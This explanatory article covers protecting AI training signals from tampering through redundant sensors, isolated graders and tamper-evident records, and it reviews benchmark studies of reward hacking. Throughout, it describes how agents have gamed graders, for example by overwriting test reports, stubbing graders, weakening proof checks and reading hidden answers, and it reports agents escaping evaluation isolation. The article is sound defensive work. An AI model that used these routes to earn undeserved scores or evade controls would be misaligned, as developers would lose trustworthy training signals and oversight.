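# Designing training signals that are hard to tamper with: redundant sensors, isolated graders and tamper-evident records

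## What a training signal measures and where it can be corrupted

A training signal is the score that a training process uses to change an AI system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that gains points for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. In chess the rules determine who won, but most practical work has no such rules, so the score depends on evidence that the work succeeded, such as software tests, counts, logs, camera images or another model's assessment. A system that can alter this evidence can get a high score without doing the work.

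*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies AI systems that manipulate several measurements at once to create the appearance of a good result. *REALab* (2020) points out that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a system cannot influence its own feedback, and that this stops being true once the system and the apparatus that scores it are in the same world or on the same computer. Model developers now plan for tampering. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes training environments as vulnerable to models that exploit leaked solutions or weak checks, and lists precautions before, during and after each run.

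### From an attempt to a score

The *agent* is the AI system being trained or tested. It acts in an environment, and an *episode* is one attempt at one task, from start to score. The *outcome* is what the designer wants to be true at the end. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of booking a flight. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

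A *measurement* is an observation used as evidence of the outcome, and a *sensor* is anything that produces one, such as a camera, a set of tests or a model acting as judge. The *grader*, which can be a program, a model or a person, turns measurements into a score. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is retiring, shows the usual arrangement. Each grader returns a number between 0 and 1, and a formula combines several of these numbers into one, which is the training signal.

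Now take a company whose import service has broken. The service should read 10,000 customer records from an old system and hand them to a receiving service, which writes them into a new database. A developer gives an agent the code and asks for a repair. The outcome is that every record arrives unchanged. Nobody is going to read 10,000 records after each of several thousand episodes, so the developer sets up three measurements:

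- A test suite runs the repaired code on a few dozen sample records and compares the results with the expected ones.
- The database supplies a row count and a checksum, a short number computed from the contents that almost certainly changes if the contents change. The developer compares it with the checksum of the original data.
- The receiving service keeps a log, with one line for each record it accepts.

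The grader is a short program that gives a score of 1 if all three measurements come out right and 0 otherwise. Let $y = 1$ if the outcome is true and $y = 0$ if it is false, and let $m_1, m_2, m_3$ be the three measurements, each 1 or 0. The score is $s = m_1 m_2 m_3$. Training pushes up the average of $s$ without using $y$. Roger and colleagues call a case with $s = 1$ and $y = 1$ a real positive, and one with $s = 1$ and $y = 0$ a fake positive. Training reinforces both equally, so each fake positive makes further ones more likely. The score then rises while the work gets no better, a gain that *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) calls illusory.

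### Six places on the path

Between the arrival of the records and the arrival of the score there are six places where an agent could break the connection.

The path begins with *the thing measured*, which an agent can fake without touching the sensor. If the database query looks at a table called "customers", the agent could fill a table of that name with a copy of the original data while the live system goes on using a damaged one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a physical example, a picture placed in front of a camera. *The sensor* comes next. The agent can rewrite the tests so that they pass on anything, or replace the checksum function with one that always returns the expected value. One of the datasets by Roger and colleagues consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault, and in some of them the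 diamond disappears but a redefined function still prints "Diamond".

Even an accurate sensor has to send its result to the grader through some *channel*, such as a network connection or lines of printed text. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this channel in SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks. The agent adds a file whose code overwrites the reported result of each test, so the report is false even though the tests are correct. The *stored record* gives the agent more time to tamper. If the receiving service's log sits on a disk for an hour before the grader reads it, the agent has an hour to add lines for 300 records that never arrived.

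The last two points on the path that an agent could corrupt are *the grader* and *the reported score*. It could change the grader so that, say, a missing log counts as a pass. Houlamy and colleagues cite a model that replaced the grader with a stub that accepted every submission. The agent could also change the score after grading. If the grader writes a 0 into a file and the training process reads the file a few seconds later, an agent with write access can change the 0 to a 1 in between, and training then uses the 1 regardless of the three measurements.

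*Tampering* means changing a measurement, a grader or a record at any of these places so that it no longer reflects the outcome. Everitt and colleagues divide the path more coarsely, separating tampering with the reward function (here, the grader) from tampering with its inputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds a route that the import example lacks. When the grader is itself a model that learns from human feedback, an agent can corrupt that feedback.

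Everitt and colleagues also offer a test for whether a given place needs protection, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's actions, through that thing, to the reward. Such a path does not prove that any agent will use it. The remedies Everitt and colleagues propose mostly change what the agent optimises, so that it gains nothing from tampering. Redundant sensors, isolation and tamper-evident records instead act on the path and leave the agent's objective unchanged.

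An attack can exploit weaknesses in several parts of the grading process. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had annotators review 456 agent runs drawn from more than 31,000 public ones, and they identified 419 separate exploits. In 110 of these, the agent got in through one weakness and obtained the reward through another, and in 106 of the 110 the two weaknesses belonged to different classes. In the most common pairing, the agent gained control over files that should have belonged to the grading side, and the score was then read from a source the agent could influence. The sample includes runs in which people deliberately elicited exploits, so it helps show how exploits combine weaknesses but is a poor guide to how common exploits are.

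### Tampering and gaps in measurement

An agent can also get an undeserved score without tampering with anything. Suppose the old and new systems encode text differently, so the developer strips accents before computing the checksum to let the two match. The repaired service turns "José" into "Jose", and no test covers accented names. The row count is right, the checksum matches and the log has its 10,000 lines. Every measurement is accurate and the grader works as written, so the score is 1 even though hundreds of customers now have the wrong name.

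This is a gap in what the developer measures. We can distinguish it from tampering fairly exactly by adapting the notation of Everitt and colleagues. A measurement is $m = f(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the state of the things the task is about and $\theta$ describes how the measurement responds to them. The designer assumes a normal value $\theta_0$. A gap is a state $x$ in which the outcome is false but $f(x, \theta_0) = 1$. Tampering moves $\theta$ outside the range the designer allowed for. It matters that $x$ covers only what the task is about, because a camera with a picture placed in front of it still records the picture accurately. Placing the picture there counts as tampering because it changes how the camera's image relates to the object of interest. The decoy table in the database counts as tampering for the same reason.

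Neither half of this definition depends on what the agent intended or understood. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same position on cheating in evaluations. It holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the result violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

People often use "reward hacking" for both problems, but they need different fixes. A developer closes a gap by measuring better, in this example by adding accented names to the tests. Tampering calls for stronger software and hardware around the measurements, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argued. Houlamy and colleagues have the clearest evidence that one remedy does little for the other problem. They moved the final judgement on coding tasks into a trusted program that the agent's code could not reach, then told a strong model to pass without solving the tasks.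 Of 307 completed attempts, 64 succeeded. None of the 64 exploited a flaw in the protective framework, but 47 exploited weak tests inherited from the original tasks. One task was to count the tokens in a dataset, and its test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file, so the model submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar result when they compared six isolation mechanisms, none of which removed any weakness in the success criterion itself. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing failed services, reports a gap like the one in the import example. Some agents intentionally substituted a temporary recovery for a durable fix, much as an agent could copy the 10,000 records across by hand and leave the import service broken.

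Tampering is not always easy to separate from other exploits. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, but say these categories overlap somewhat. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that downloaded the hidden answers to a data-matching task and submitted a reformatted copy. The agent altered nothing, so it did not tamper by the definition above, but a designer who prevents agents from changing the grader's files will also want to prevent them from reading those files.

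### Three protections and the questions they answer

Suppose the agent forges the row count and checksum but cannot reach the receiving service. The database then reports 10,000 rows, but the service's log has only 9,700 lines. Comparing several independent sensors lets the designer detect this kind of partial tampering, which corrupts some measurements and leaves others accurate. Disagreement does not by itself show which sensor is wrong, or that anyone tampered, because ordinary faults also disturb measurements. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes how a step limit or server failure can stop an agent early, after which the benchmark may count the run as wrong. Agreement does not rule out tampering either, since an agent that corrupts all three measurements consistently leaves no discrepancy to detect.

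Isolation limits who could have changed the grader, the original tests and the score file. The developer puts them on a machine the agent can't access, and copies over only the repaired code and other declared outputs. If the score file later turns out to be wrong, the developer can rule out tampering with it by the agent, provided the isolation holds. But isolation can't cover the whole path. The agent has to change the import service to repair it, so the first place on the path, the thing measured, stays partly under the agent's control.

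Some records have to be stored where someone could alter them. Making these records tamper-evident allows a later check to detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. For instance, the developer can store a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents) somewhere else beforehand. If the agent then adds 300 lines to the log, the log's hash will no longer match the stored one. This check can't detect a line that was already false when the receiving service wrote it, because the hash will still match.

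*RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning engineering, combines three kinds of evidence. It hashes the evaluation code to detect changes, logs file access to detect attempts to read protected data, and compares the reported result with the true one. If the results differ but there is no sign of tampering or leakage, the benchmark labels the episode inconclusive, which seems right because a mismatch can have many innocent causes.

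### The cost of tampering

No protection of this sort makes tampering impossible, so a designer needs some way to express how hard it has become. The *cost of tampering* is the effort of the cheapest tampering that earns full reward without setting off an alarm. In symbols,

$$C = \min_{a \in A} e(a),$$

where $A$ is the set of ways to tamper that end with full score and no alarm, and $e(a)$ is the effort each one takes. Effort might mean commands, attempts or hours of computing, as long as the unit stays the same throughout a comparison.

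Under this definition, tampering is only as hard as the easiest route. Suppose, using invented figures for the import example, that an agent needs 10 commands to rewrite the tests, 40 to forge the row count and checksum, 200 to forge the log, and 2 to overwrite the score file. The grader requires all three measurements to pass, so forging them takes 250 commands. The minimum is still 2, because the agent can overwrite the score file instead, and a fourth sensor wouldn't change that. Moving the score file out of reach raises the minimum to 250. If the agent can then find and use, in 30 commands, a single administrator password that opens all three sensors, the minimum falls to 30.

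How hard it is to tamper with a grader also depends on what the attacker knows. Houlamy and colleagues ran their attacking model twice on each task, first with only a description of the defence and then with the grading code as well. The model never saw the expected answers. The framework rejected 84% of completed attempts in the first condition and 75% in the second. Most of that difference comes from weak tests, which are gaps in the grading rather than tampering. In the passes closest to tampering, the agent's code took over the program that reported its behaviour. This happened in none of the 139 attempts with only the description and in three of the 168 with the grading code. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the expected direction, and it is safer for a designer to assume that the agent has read the grader.

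The effort needed to tamper may deter an agent on an easy task but not on a hard one, because the alternative to tampering is doing the work. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text versions of puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi and gave them to five models at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the harder the puzzle, the more often the model took the shortcut. Some of these shortcuts only required reading a hidden file, so the result applies to tampering only by analogy. In another experiment, three models each played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Training is likely to strengthen this pattern, since a score of 1 changes the agent in a way that makes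 the same route easier to take next time. For a training signal, the effort to estimate is therefore the effort of finding a way to tamper for the first time.

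## Keeping the grader and its inputs out of the agent's reach

With the invented figures for the import example, an agent needed 250 commands to forge all three measurements but only 2 to overwrite the score file. Making tampering harder therefore starts with protecting the score file, the grader and anything else the agent has no reason to touch. The usual remedy is a *separate grading environment*, a machine or container that the agent cannot access. A container is a compartment of a computer with its own files and processes. The designer copies only declared outputs into this environment for scoring, and has to decide what belongs there and what stays with the agent.

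### Listing what affects the score

The designer writes down every file, program, service and password that could change the score, and notes who can read it and who can write it. For the import task the list might look like this:

| Resource | What the agent needs | The copy used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the import service | Read and write | Crosses to the grading environment after the episode |
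| The 10,000 original records | Read | Stays in the grading environment |
| Tests and their expected results | Nothing | Stays in the grading environment |
| Checksum program and expected checksum | Nothing | Stays in the grading environment |
| New database and receiving service's log | Write, by running the import | Starts empty in the grading environment |
| Grader and score file | Nothing | Stays in the grading environment |
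| Passwords and settings for the above | Only those for its own copies | Stays in the grading environment |

The database and the log are harder to protect because the agent has to run the import to find out whether its repair works. It therefore needs a database to write to, and it can forge anything it can write. The developer can let the agent keep that database for practice and ignore it when scoring. After the episode, the grading environment takes the repaired code, starts an empty database and its own receiving service, and imports the 10,000 records again. The row count, the checksum and the log then come from a run in which the agent took no part, so adding a decoy table or 300 invented log lines to the practice copy doesn't affect the score. This method requires a second import for every episode.

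When work can't be repeated, such as sending an email to a customer, the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the agent's account of what it did. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, scores each run from the full history of the agent's interactions, outside services' own logs of the requests they received, and a snapshot of the environment after the run. When service logs are used for grading, the agent must not be able to write to them either.

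The safeguards in *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, cover several things a designer might overlook. Before grading, its operators stop any process the agent has left running. The grader ignores instruction files that the agent left in the workspace, and the step that collects the agent's changes doesn't rely on the workspace's version-control settings, because those could hide an edit. The benchmark also records warning signs for each attempt, such as altered system software or a reward file that existed before grading. *sudo L7* copies its scoring rubric into the agent's container once the agent has finished, and sharing a container makes leftovers matter more. A grading environment that starts clean has fewer of them.

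### Choosing what may cross

In the import example, the only declared output is the folder with the service's source code. If the developer declared the whole project directory instead, the agent's edited tests would be transferred with the code and might replace the originals. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes generating a first version of the list of declared outputs automatically by running a reference solution and recording which files it changes.

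The format of an output matters as well as its location. Some file formats can contain code that runs when another program opens the file, so a grader that loads such a file lets whoever wrote it control the grader. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give designers a checklist of 30 questions drawn from past failures. They advise never executing text supplied by the agent, reading structured data with a proper parser, and rejecting anything that doesn't match the expected layout. They also recommend copying the agent's files out of its environment before inspecting them, keeping reference answers off the agent's file system, and verifying the evaluation scripts before each use. If the agent and the grader have to share an environment, the operating system's file permissions should separate them.

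Wang and colleagues also have evidence that designers should separate the grader from the agent early. They built an automated auditor, BenchJack, which found exploits that gave near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any task. A coding agent then patched the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had properties such as strong isolation and structured outputs. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same environment, BenchJack could usually get around the patch. Further rounds of attack and repair helped the four benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues think the others need a redesign.

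### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

Once the boundary exists, the designer needs some way to tell whether it is complete. Zheng and colleagues traced known attacks on benchmarks back to the point where each one got through, and put two attacks in the same group only if the same repair would stop both. They ended up with seven conditions, which work well as a checklist:

1. **Hidden material stays hidden.** The agent can't read the expected test results or any other file that contains answers.
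2. **The agent cannot write what the grader owns.** This covers the tests, the checksum program and the grader, but also their settings and the software they depend on.
3. **Only declared outputs cross.** Nothing reaches the grader except the source folder of the import service.
4. **The score comes from the grader.** The training process takes the number from the grader itself and never from a file that the agent could have written beforehand.
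5. **Failures give no reward.** If the import hangs, the log is missing or the row count is unreadable, the agent gets nothing.
6. **Nothing leaks between episodes.** Databases and caches start afresh, and error messages from one attempt don't reveal hidden results to the next.
7. **A pass means what it should.** A customer called José still has his accent after the import.

Engineers say that a system that meets the fifth condition *fails closed*. The rule can apply to more than the checks. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), for example, also sets the reward to 0 when there is a gap in the signed record of the agent's actions.

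Zheng and colleagues wrote the first six conditions as a small formal model of an evaluation, from set-up through grading to the release of results, and used a model checker to search for states that break a condition. They also required at least one honest way to pass, because otherwise a grader that rejects everything would satisfy the model. The seventh condition is outside the formal proof because it depends on what the task is for, and the model only records that someone still has to judge it. One easy partial test, from Wang and colleagues' checklist, is to run an agent that submits nothing, since any task on which it scores above zero has a flaw.

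### How the conditions fail in practice

Of the 456 runs that Zheng and colleagues examined, 383 came from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks, and the rest came from SkillsBench and ClawsBench. Three annotators reviewed each run independently. They found reward hacking in 314 runs (69%), 80 of which contained more than one independent exploit. The sample includes deliberately elicited exploits, so 69% is not the rate for agent runs in general. The Terminal-Bench 3 exploits mostly relied on inadequate success criteria or on the agent controlling things the grader should have controlled. In ClawsBench, where agents work with simulated office services, almost all exploits began with access to hidden material.

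When an exploit combined several weaknesses, each kind tended to appear at the same point in the chain. Exposure of material meant to be hidden was the first step 69 times and the final step only 4 times. Taking the score from the wrong source, or accepting a failure as a pass, was the first step 5 times and the final step 77 times. A typical chain therefore starts with something the agent can read or change and ends with a careless step in collecting the score. The most common pairing, with 24 cases, was control of the grader's files followed by a score from an untrustworthy source. Control of the grader's files led to a failure being counted as a pass in another 21 cases, and an undeclared file led to the same result in 13.

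These last two groups account for 34 of the 110 chains. A grader that failed closed would have stopped all 34 at the final step, even with the earlier weakness still in place. This modest change to the grader's code is worthwhile, and isolation is no substitute for it, as the comparison of isolation mechanisms below shows.

The exploits also came fairly late in a run, usually after legitimate work on the task. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through, and the median first success came 76% of the way through. The weaknesses, however, were there from the start. The most common one that the annotators could classify was a writable copy of something the grader relied on, which an inventory of read and write access should catch before the first episode.

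The annotators could not classify the enabling weakness in 43% of cases. About half of their notes on these cases describe agents that tried to exploit something the grader never used, so the attempts had no effect. Another fifth describe graders that loaded the agent's output in a format that can run code, a problem that plain data formats avoid.

### Comparing isolation mechanisms

A full separate environment is the most laborious of several ways to restrict an agent. Annotators had found 419 exploits in 178 task packages (the files that define a task, its environment and its tests), and Zheng and colleagues checked which of these exploits each of six mechanisms would have made impossible by itself. They counted a package as protected on a condition only if the mechanism stopped every known exploit that broke that condition.

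| Mechanism used alone | Share of exposed packages protected |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | 82–95% on each of conditions 1 to 4; also the only one to help with leaks between episodes |
| Hiding the grading files until the agent has finished | Most of what a separate environment achieves for hidden material |
| Running the agent as a user without special privileges | About half for hidden material, and about half for files the grader owns |
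| Making task files read-only | About a third for files the grader owns |
| Restricting system calls and other low-level powers | About 2% |
| Blocking outside network access | About 2% |

No mechanism protected any package against accepting failures as passes or against inadequate tests. Both flaws depend on how the grader interprets what it receives, and moving the grader to another machine doesn't change that. Giving each trial a fresh environment and limiting its computing resources also removed none of the known exploits.

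A designer with little time could begin by adding the grading files only after the agent has stopped, as *Claw-Eval* does. This prevents most leaks of hidden material, because most come from files left in the agent's environment. But it does little to protect the route from the grader to the score. Of the six measures, only the separate environment fully closed routes that used undeclared files or an untrustworthy source for the score.

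Even the separate environment left between 5% and 18% of the exposed packages open, depending on the condition. In the formal model, this separation completely blocks hidden material from reaching the agent, but real tasks have channels that the model treats as public. For example, an answer may be on a public website or in a mailbox that the agent has to search for its task.

The 2% for network access reflects the routes agents took when easier local ones were available. Once a separate environment has closed the local routes, an agent that still looks for a shortcut has more reason to try the network, so blocking it may then be worth much more than 2%. The other figures in the table need the same caution, because Zheng and colleagues tested each mechanism against past exploits and did not let agents adapt to it.

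### Locking the grader and locking the data

*RewardHackingAgents* tests two defenses on live agents. The agent's job is to improve a small machine-learning model that classifies credit risks, images or film reviews. It can cheat by editing the code that computes the model's test result or by training the model on the held-out test data. The first defense scores the model with an untouched copy of the evaluation code kept outside the workspace. The agent can still edit the copy inside, but the edit doesn't affect the score. The second defense blocks access to the test data during training. Each episode runs with neither defense, one of them, or both.

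The first experiment used scripted attacks that tried both forms of cheating, with 120 episodes for each combination of locks and each of two language models. With no locks, both attacks always worked. Either lock alone always stopped the attack it covered, but the other attack always worked, so the agent could still cheat in every episode. This is expected when the cost of tampering is defined as a minimum. With both locks, no attack succeeded with either model, which puts the true success rate below about 3% for these particular attacks. This last result is weaker evidence about tampering in general, because the scripts tried only the two attacks that the locks were built to stop.

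In a second experiment, the agents had no script and were told only to improve the test result. They changed the evaluation code in half of the episodes. According to the logs, they never read test data during training. When they could change the evaluation code, the reported result was often well above the true one. Locking the evaluation code reduced successful cheating to zero.

The rate of one half was the same for both language models, and each ran in two agent set-ups with equal numbers of episodes. The rate would be exactly one half if one set-up always edited the evaluation code and the other never did. The count also includes changes made to the evaluation script for any reason, and both models were small (TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen). The finding of no data leaks is also uncertain, because the logging can miss files read by a separate process that the agent's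 code starts.

The locks caused no false alarms with a control agent that changed nothing, and using both added only about 2% to the median running time. With the unscripted agents, locking the evaluation code added roughly 25–31%, because they triggered more rounds of evaluation, each of which needed a trusted calculation. Designers should therefore measure the overhead with agents that behave like the ones in training.

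### How an isolated grader can still be misled

Two runs from Terminal-Bench 3 received full marks from graders in separate environments that the agents never entered. In one, the task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language whose core checks each step of a proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch with the submitted files, as designed. But those files included some of the settings that determined how strictly Lean would check the proof. The agent could therefore weaken the check using only the files it was allowed to submit, and the grader accepted something that wasn't a proof.

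Zheng and colleagues argue that banning the setting this agent used is not enough, since the next agent may find another. The more general fix is to have the grader control the checker's settings and take only the proof from the agent. In the import example, the grading environment would supply its own database configuration, even if the project folder contains one.

The other run is the data-matching task in which the agent downloaded the hidden answers. The task was to group billing records by customer and submit the groups. The agent's file passed all ten tests, and it received the same reward as another agent that worked out the groups from the records. The grader could not distinguish the two runs because a list of groups does not show how it was produced. Isolating the grader could not prevent this, since the answers were also on a public site. Keeping the answers private would have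 helped, as would asking for a program that groups records and running it on records the agent had never seen.

Running a submitted program can also let it tamper with the grader, as happened in a third case. The agent had to write a program that plans the movements of a two-legged robot, and the grader ran the program and then simulated the robot. The submitted program altered the grader's description of the robot so that almost any movement would pass. During the episode, the agent had written only to its own files. The program made the change later, inside the grading environment, where a log would record it as an action of the grader's own process.

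The import task has the same weakness because the grading environment must run the repaired code, so it needs a second boundary inside the first. The developer can run the import in one container, which holds only the code, the original records and a new database, and keep the tests, the checksum program and the grader in another. *Signed RL Environments* uses a similar inner boundary. Submitted code runs inside it without privileges and can't see the hidden test cases or the scoring program. Each case runs in its own process that returns only an answer, so nothing the code prints can substitute for a result.

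The software that runs the containers also belongs on the list of resources. In a SkillsBench task, an agent without special privileges found that it could reach the service managing its container from inside, and used that service to place a file in a folder the agent had no permission to write to. The grader rejected the file and the reward was 0. But inspecting the task could not have revealed the weakness, because the service didn't appear in any of the task's files. Every benchmark on the same infrastructure would have the same weakness.

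Isolation can also fail on a larger scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company has since added network controls that should stop an agent from reaching the internet or other internal networks by compromising a single workload or supporting service. The same principle is useful for a grading environment, where one shared password would again become the easiest way in.

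### Checking whether the boundary held

A designer can look for weaknesses before training starts. BenchShield, which Zheng and colleagues built around their seven conditions, analyses a task's files and traces the possible routes from the agent to the score. Over five attempts, it reconstructed the complete chain for 77% of the known exploits in Terminal-Bench 3, 88% in SkillsBench and all of those in ClawsBench. On the same benchmarks, BenchJack did so for 23%, 25% and 94%. The comparison probably overstates BenchShield's advantage somewhat, because Zheng and colleagues switched off BenchJack's ability to build and try exploits and translated its findings into their own categories.

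An agent doesn't necessarily use every route open to it. To check whether it used one, BenchShield records events on the host, the computer that runs the containers. These records show which files crossed to the grader, what the grader read and where the score came from. Most of this is missing from the agent's transcript, the record of its messages and commands. In the Lean run, for example, the agent also tried to alter some stored build files and then gave up. The transcript includes the attempt, but only the host's records show that the altered files never reached the grader.

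Zheng and colleagues tested this on 144 runs: 34 honest runs on safe tasks, 50 honest runs on tasks with an open weakness, and 60 replayed exploits. BenchShield returned a verdict on 126 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. It returned no verdict on the other 18 because the evidence was unclear, so it classified 84% of all the runs correctly. In the five wrong verdicts, it flagged three honest agents as cheating and classified two exploits as open weaknesses that nobody had used. It classified none of the 60 exploits as clean.

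A language model given only the task, the transcript and the final result did far worse. It classified 40 runs three times each and was right 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. By majority vote of the three judgments, it missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. These were different runs from the 144, so the gap between 96% and 36% only roughly measures what host records add. Still, the errors in both directions suggest that designers shouldn't rely on a transcript reader alone to check whether the agent earned its reward.

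BenchShield also never certified an honest run as clean if the task had an open weakness. If training rewarded only certified runs, honest agents would get no reward on such a task until someone repaired it, which is a reason to repair tasks before training.

Comparing the recorded events with the first six conditions takes less than two minutes and needs no language model, so a designer can do it for every episode. Judging whether the submitted work is what the task was meant to produce requires several models, each given a different part of the evidence, and brings the cost of the full check to between $5 and $10 per run. Checking 5,000 episodes of the import task this way would cost $25,000 to $50,000, so a designer might reasonably reserve the full check for a random sample and for episodes in which something looks wrong.

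## How many sensors are needed to detect or correct corruption

A separate grading environment can repeat the import with an empty database, but some work happens only once. If the repaired service has to write directly to a live system, the grader depends on sensors that ran while the agent was working, and the agent may have tampered with some of them. Extra sensors can help with *detection*, which means noticing that some reading is false, and with *correction*, which means finding the true value despite the false readings. Correction takes more sensors than detection.

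### Counting with five sensors

Suppose five sensors each count the records that arrive. Each sensor is accurate unless the agent corrupts it, so without corruption any one of them would be enough. The true count is 9,700, but the agent wants the grader to see 10,000, so every sensor it corrupts reports 10,000.

| Sensors corrupted | Reports of 9,700 | Reports of 10,000 | Do the readings conflict? | Majority |
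|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | No | True |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes | True |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes | True |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes | False |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Yes | False |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | No | False |

With five sensors, the designer can detect up to four corrupted ones, because the fifth still contradicts them, but can outvote only two. No other rule would do better. If the agent can corrupt three sensors, then three reports of 10,000 and two of 9,700 could mean either that 9,700 records arrived and it corrupted three sensors, or that 10,000 arrived and it corrupted two. With $p$ sensors of this kind, the designer can detect up to $p-1$ corrupted ones, but correcting $s$ of them requires at least $2s+1$ sensors.

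If the agent only ever pushes counts upwards, one uncorrupted sensor is enough, because the lowest reading is then the true count. The agent has a reason to push counts upwards, since it gains from high scores, but a sensor that breaks and reports too few records would make the lowest reading wrong.

A designer can't reach the limits for both detection and correction with the same rule. If the grader accepts a vote of four to one and raises an alarm at three to two, it corrects one false reading and detects two or three, but it accepts four matching false readings. Tolerating faulty sensors also makes tampering easier. With the invented figures for the import example, forging all three measurements took 250 commands. If any two are enough, the agent needs only 50 because it can leave the log alone.

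### Systems in which no single sensor shows everything

Most sensors show only part of what matters. Control engineers have studied this case for dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to known rules. In the linear version,

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the commands given to the system, and $y$ the readings of $p$ sensors. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe how the system and its sensors work. The vector $a$ holds the amounts by which an attacker changes the readings, so its entries are zero for untouched sensors. A system is *observable* if its true readings over several time steps determine its state. For example, the state of a cart on a track is its position and speed. A position sensor makes the cart observable because two successive positions give its speed. A speedometer alone doesn't, because its readings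 don't depend on where the cart started.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *s-sparse observable* if it stays observable after any $s$ sensors are removed. They prove that a designer can recover the state despite up to $s$ corrupted sensors exactly when the system is $2s$-sparse observable. The false readings can take any values, but the attacker must keep to the same set of at most $s$ sensors.

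If the cart has three position sensors and two speedometers, it stays observable without any two of the five, but not without all three position sensors. It is therefore 2-sparse observable, and the designer can correct only one corrupted sensor. If the attacker shifts two position sensors by the same ten metres, the designer can see that the third disagrees with them, but can't use the speedometers to tell which position is right.

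The proof compares two explanations of the same readings. Let $O$ be the matrix that turns a starting state into the readings it would produce over the whole period, and let $E$ collect the attacker's changes. Suppose a state $x$ with changes $E$ and a different state $x'$ with changes $E'$ produce identical readings:

$$Ox + E = Ox' + E', \quad\text{so}\quad O(x-x') = E'-E.$$

Each of $E$ and $E'$ affects at most $s$ sensors, so the right-hand side is zero for all but at most $2s$ sensors. The remaining sensors would read the same in both states. Removing those $2s$ sensors would then leave an unobservable system, which contradicts $2s$-sparse observability. Therefore, only one state can explain the readings.

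The other half of the proof shows how to attack a system that stops being observable without some set of $2s$ sensors. There are two states that the remaining sensors can't distinguish. When the system is in one of them, the attacker leaves $s$ sensors in the set alone and makes the other $s$ report what they would show in the other state. Either state could then have produced the readings with $s$ corrupted sensors, so no method of analysis can tell which is true.

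If $s$ is at least half of $p$, removing $2s$ sensors removes all of them and leaves nothing to observe. Correction therefore always requires that fewer than half of the sensors be corrupted, though the cart example shows that even this may not be enough.

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that recovery is possible even with more than half of the sensors corrupted. But Liu's first theorem guarantees only a list of candidate states that includes the true one. One of Liu's methods chooses from such a list by looking for a value that occurs more than once. In the five-sensor example with three corrupted, the true count occurs twice and the false one three times, so both meet this test. The method may work if the attacker's false readings differ from one another, but a designer can't rely on an agent to make that mistake.

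The October 2026 survey *Sparsity in control problems* still gives $2s$-sparse observability as the condition for a unique answer. It also justifies assuming that the corrupted set stays fixed, because taking over a sensor usually takes a long time compared with changes in the system. That assumption is reasonable for a power plant, but an agent with a command line might corrupt one sensor, restore it and move to the next within minutes. For training, $s$ should therefore count every sensor the agent corrupts at any point in the episode.

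### Counting the sensors that would notice

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) derives the same limits from the theory of error-correcting codes, which allow a receiver to repair a damaged message. Let $d$ be the smallest number of sensors whose readings differ between any two different states. The designer can detect up to $d-1$ corrupted sensors and correct any number below $d/2$. The five record counters have $d=5$, which gives limits of four for detection and two for correction. The cart has $d=3$, because two different positions at the same speed change only the three position sensors.

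Mishra and colleagues point out that this reasoning also holds for non-linear systems without noise, so a designer can apply it to software. In the import example, suppose the faulty service delivers all 10,000 records but garbles 300 of them. The log still has 10,000 lines, and the tests still pass if none of their few dozen samples is garbled. Only the checksum differs from that of a correct import, so the count for these two outcomes is 1 and the designer can't detect even one corrupted sensor. The agent can forge the checksum and leave the other two sensors alone. Adding two more counters of arriving records would bring the total to five sensors but leave the count at 1. A count of 0 would mean that every sensor gives the same reading for both outcomes, which is a gap in measurement rather than tampering.

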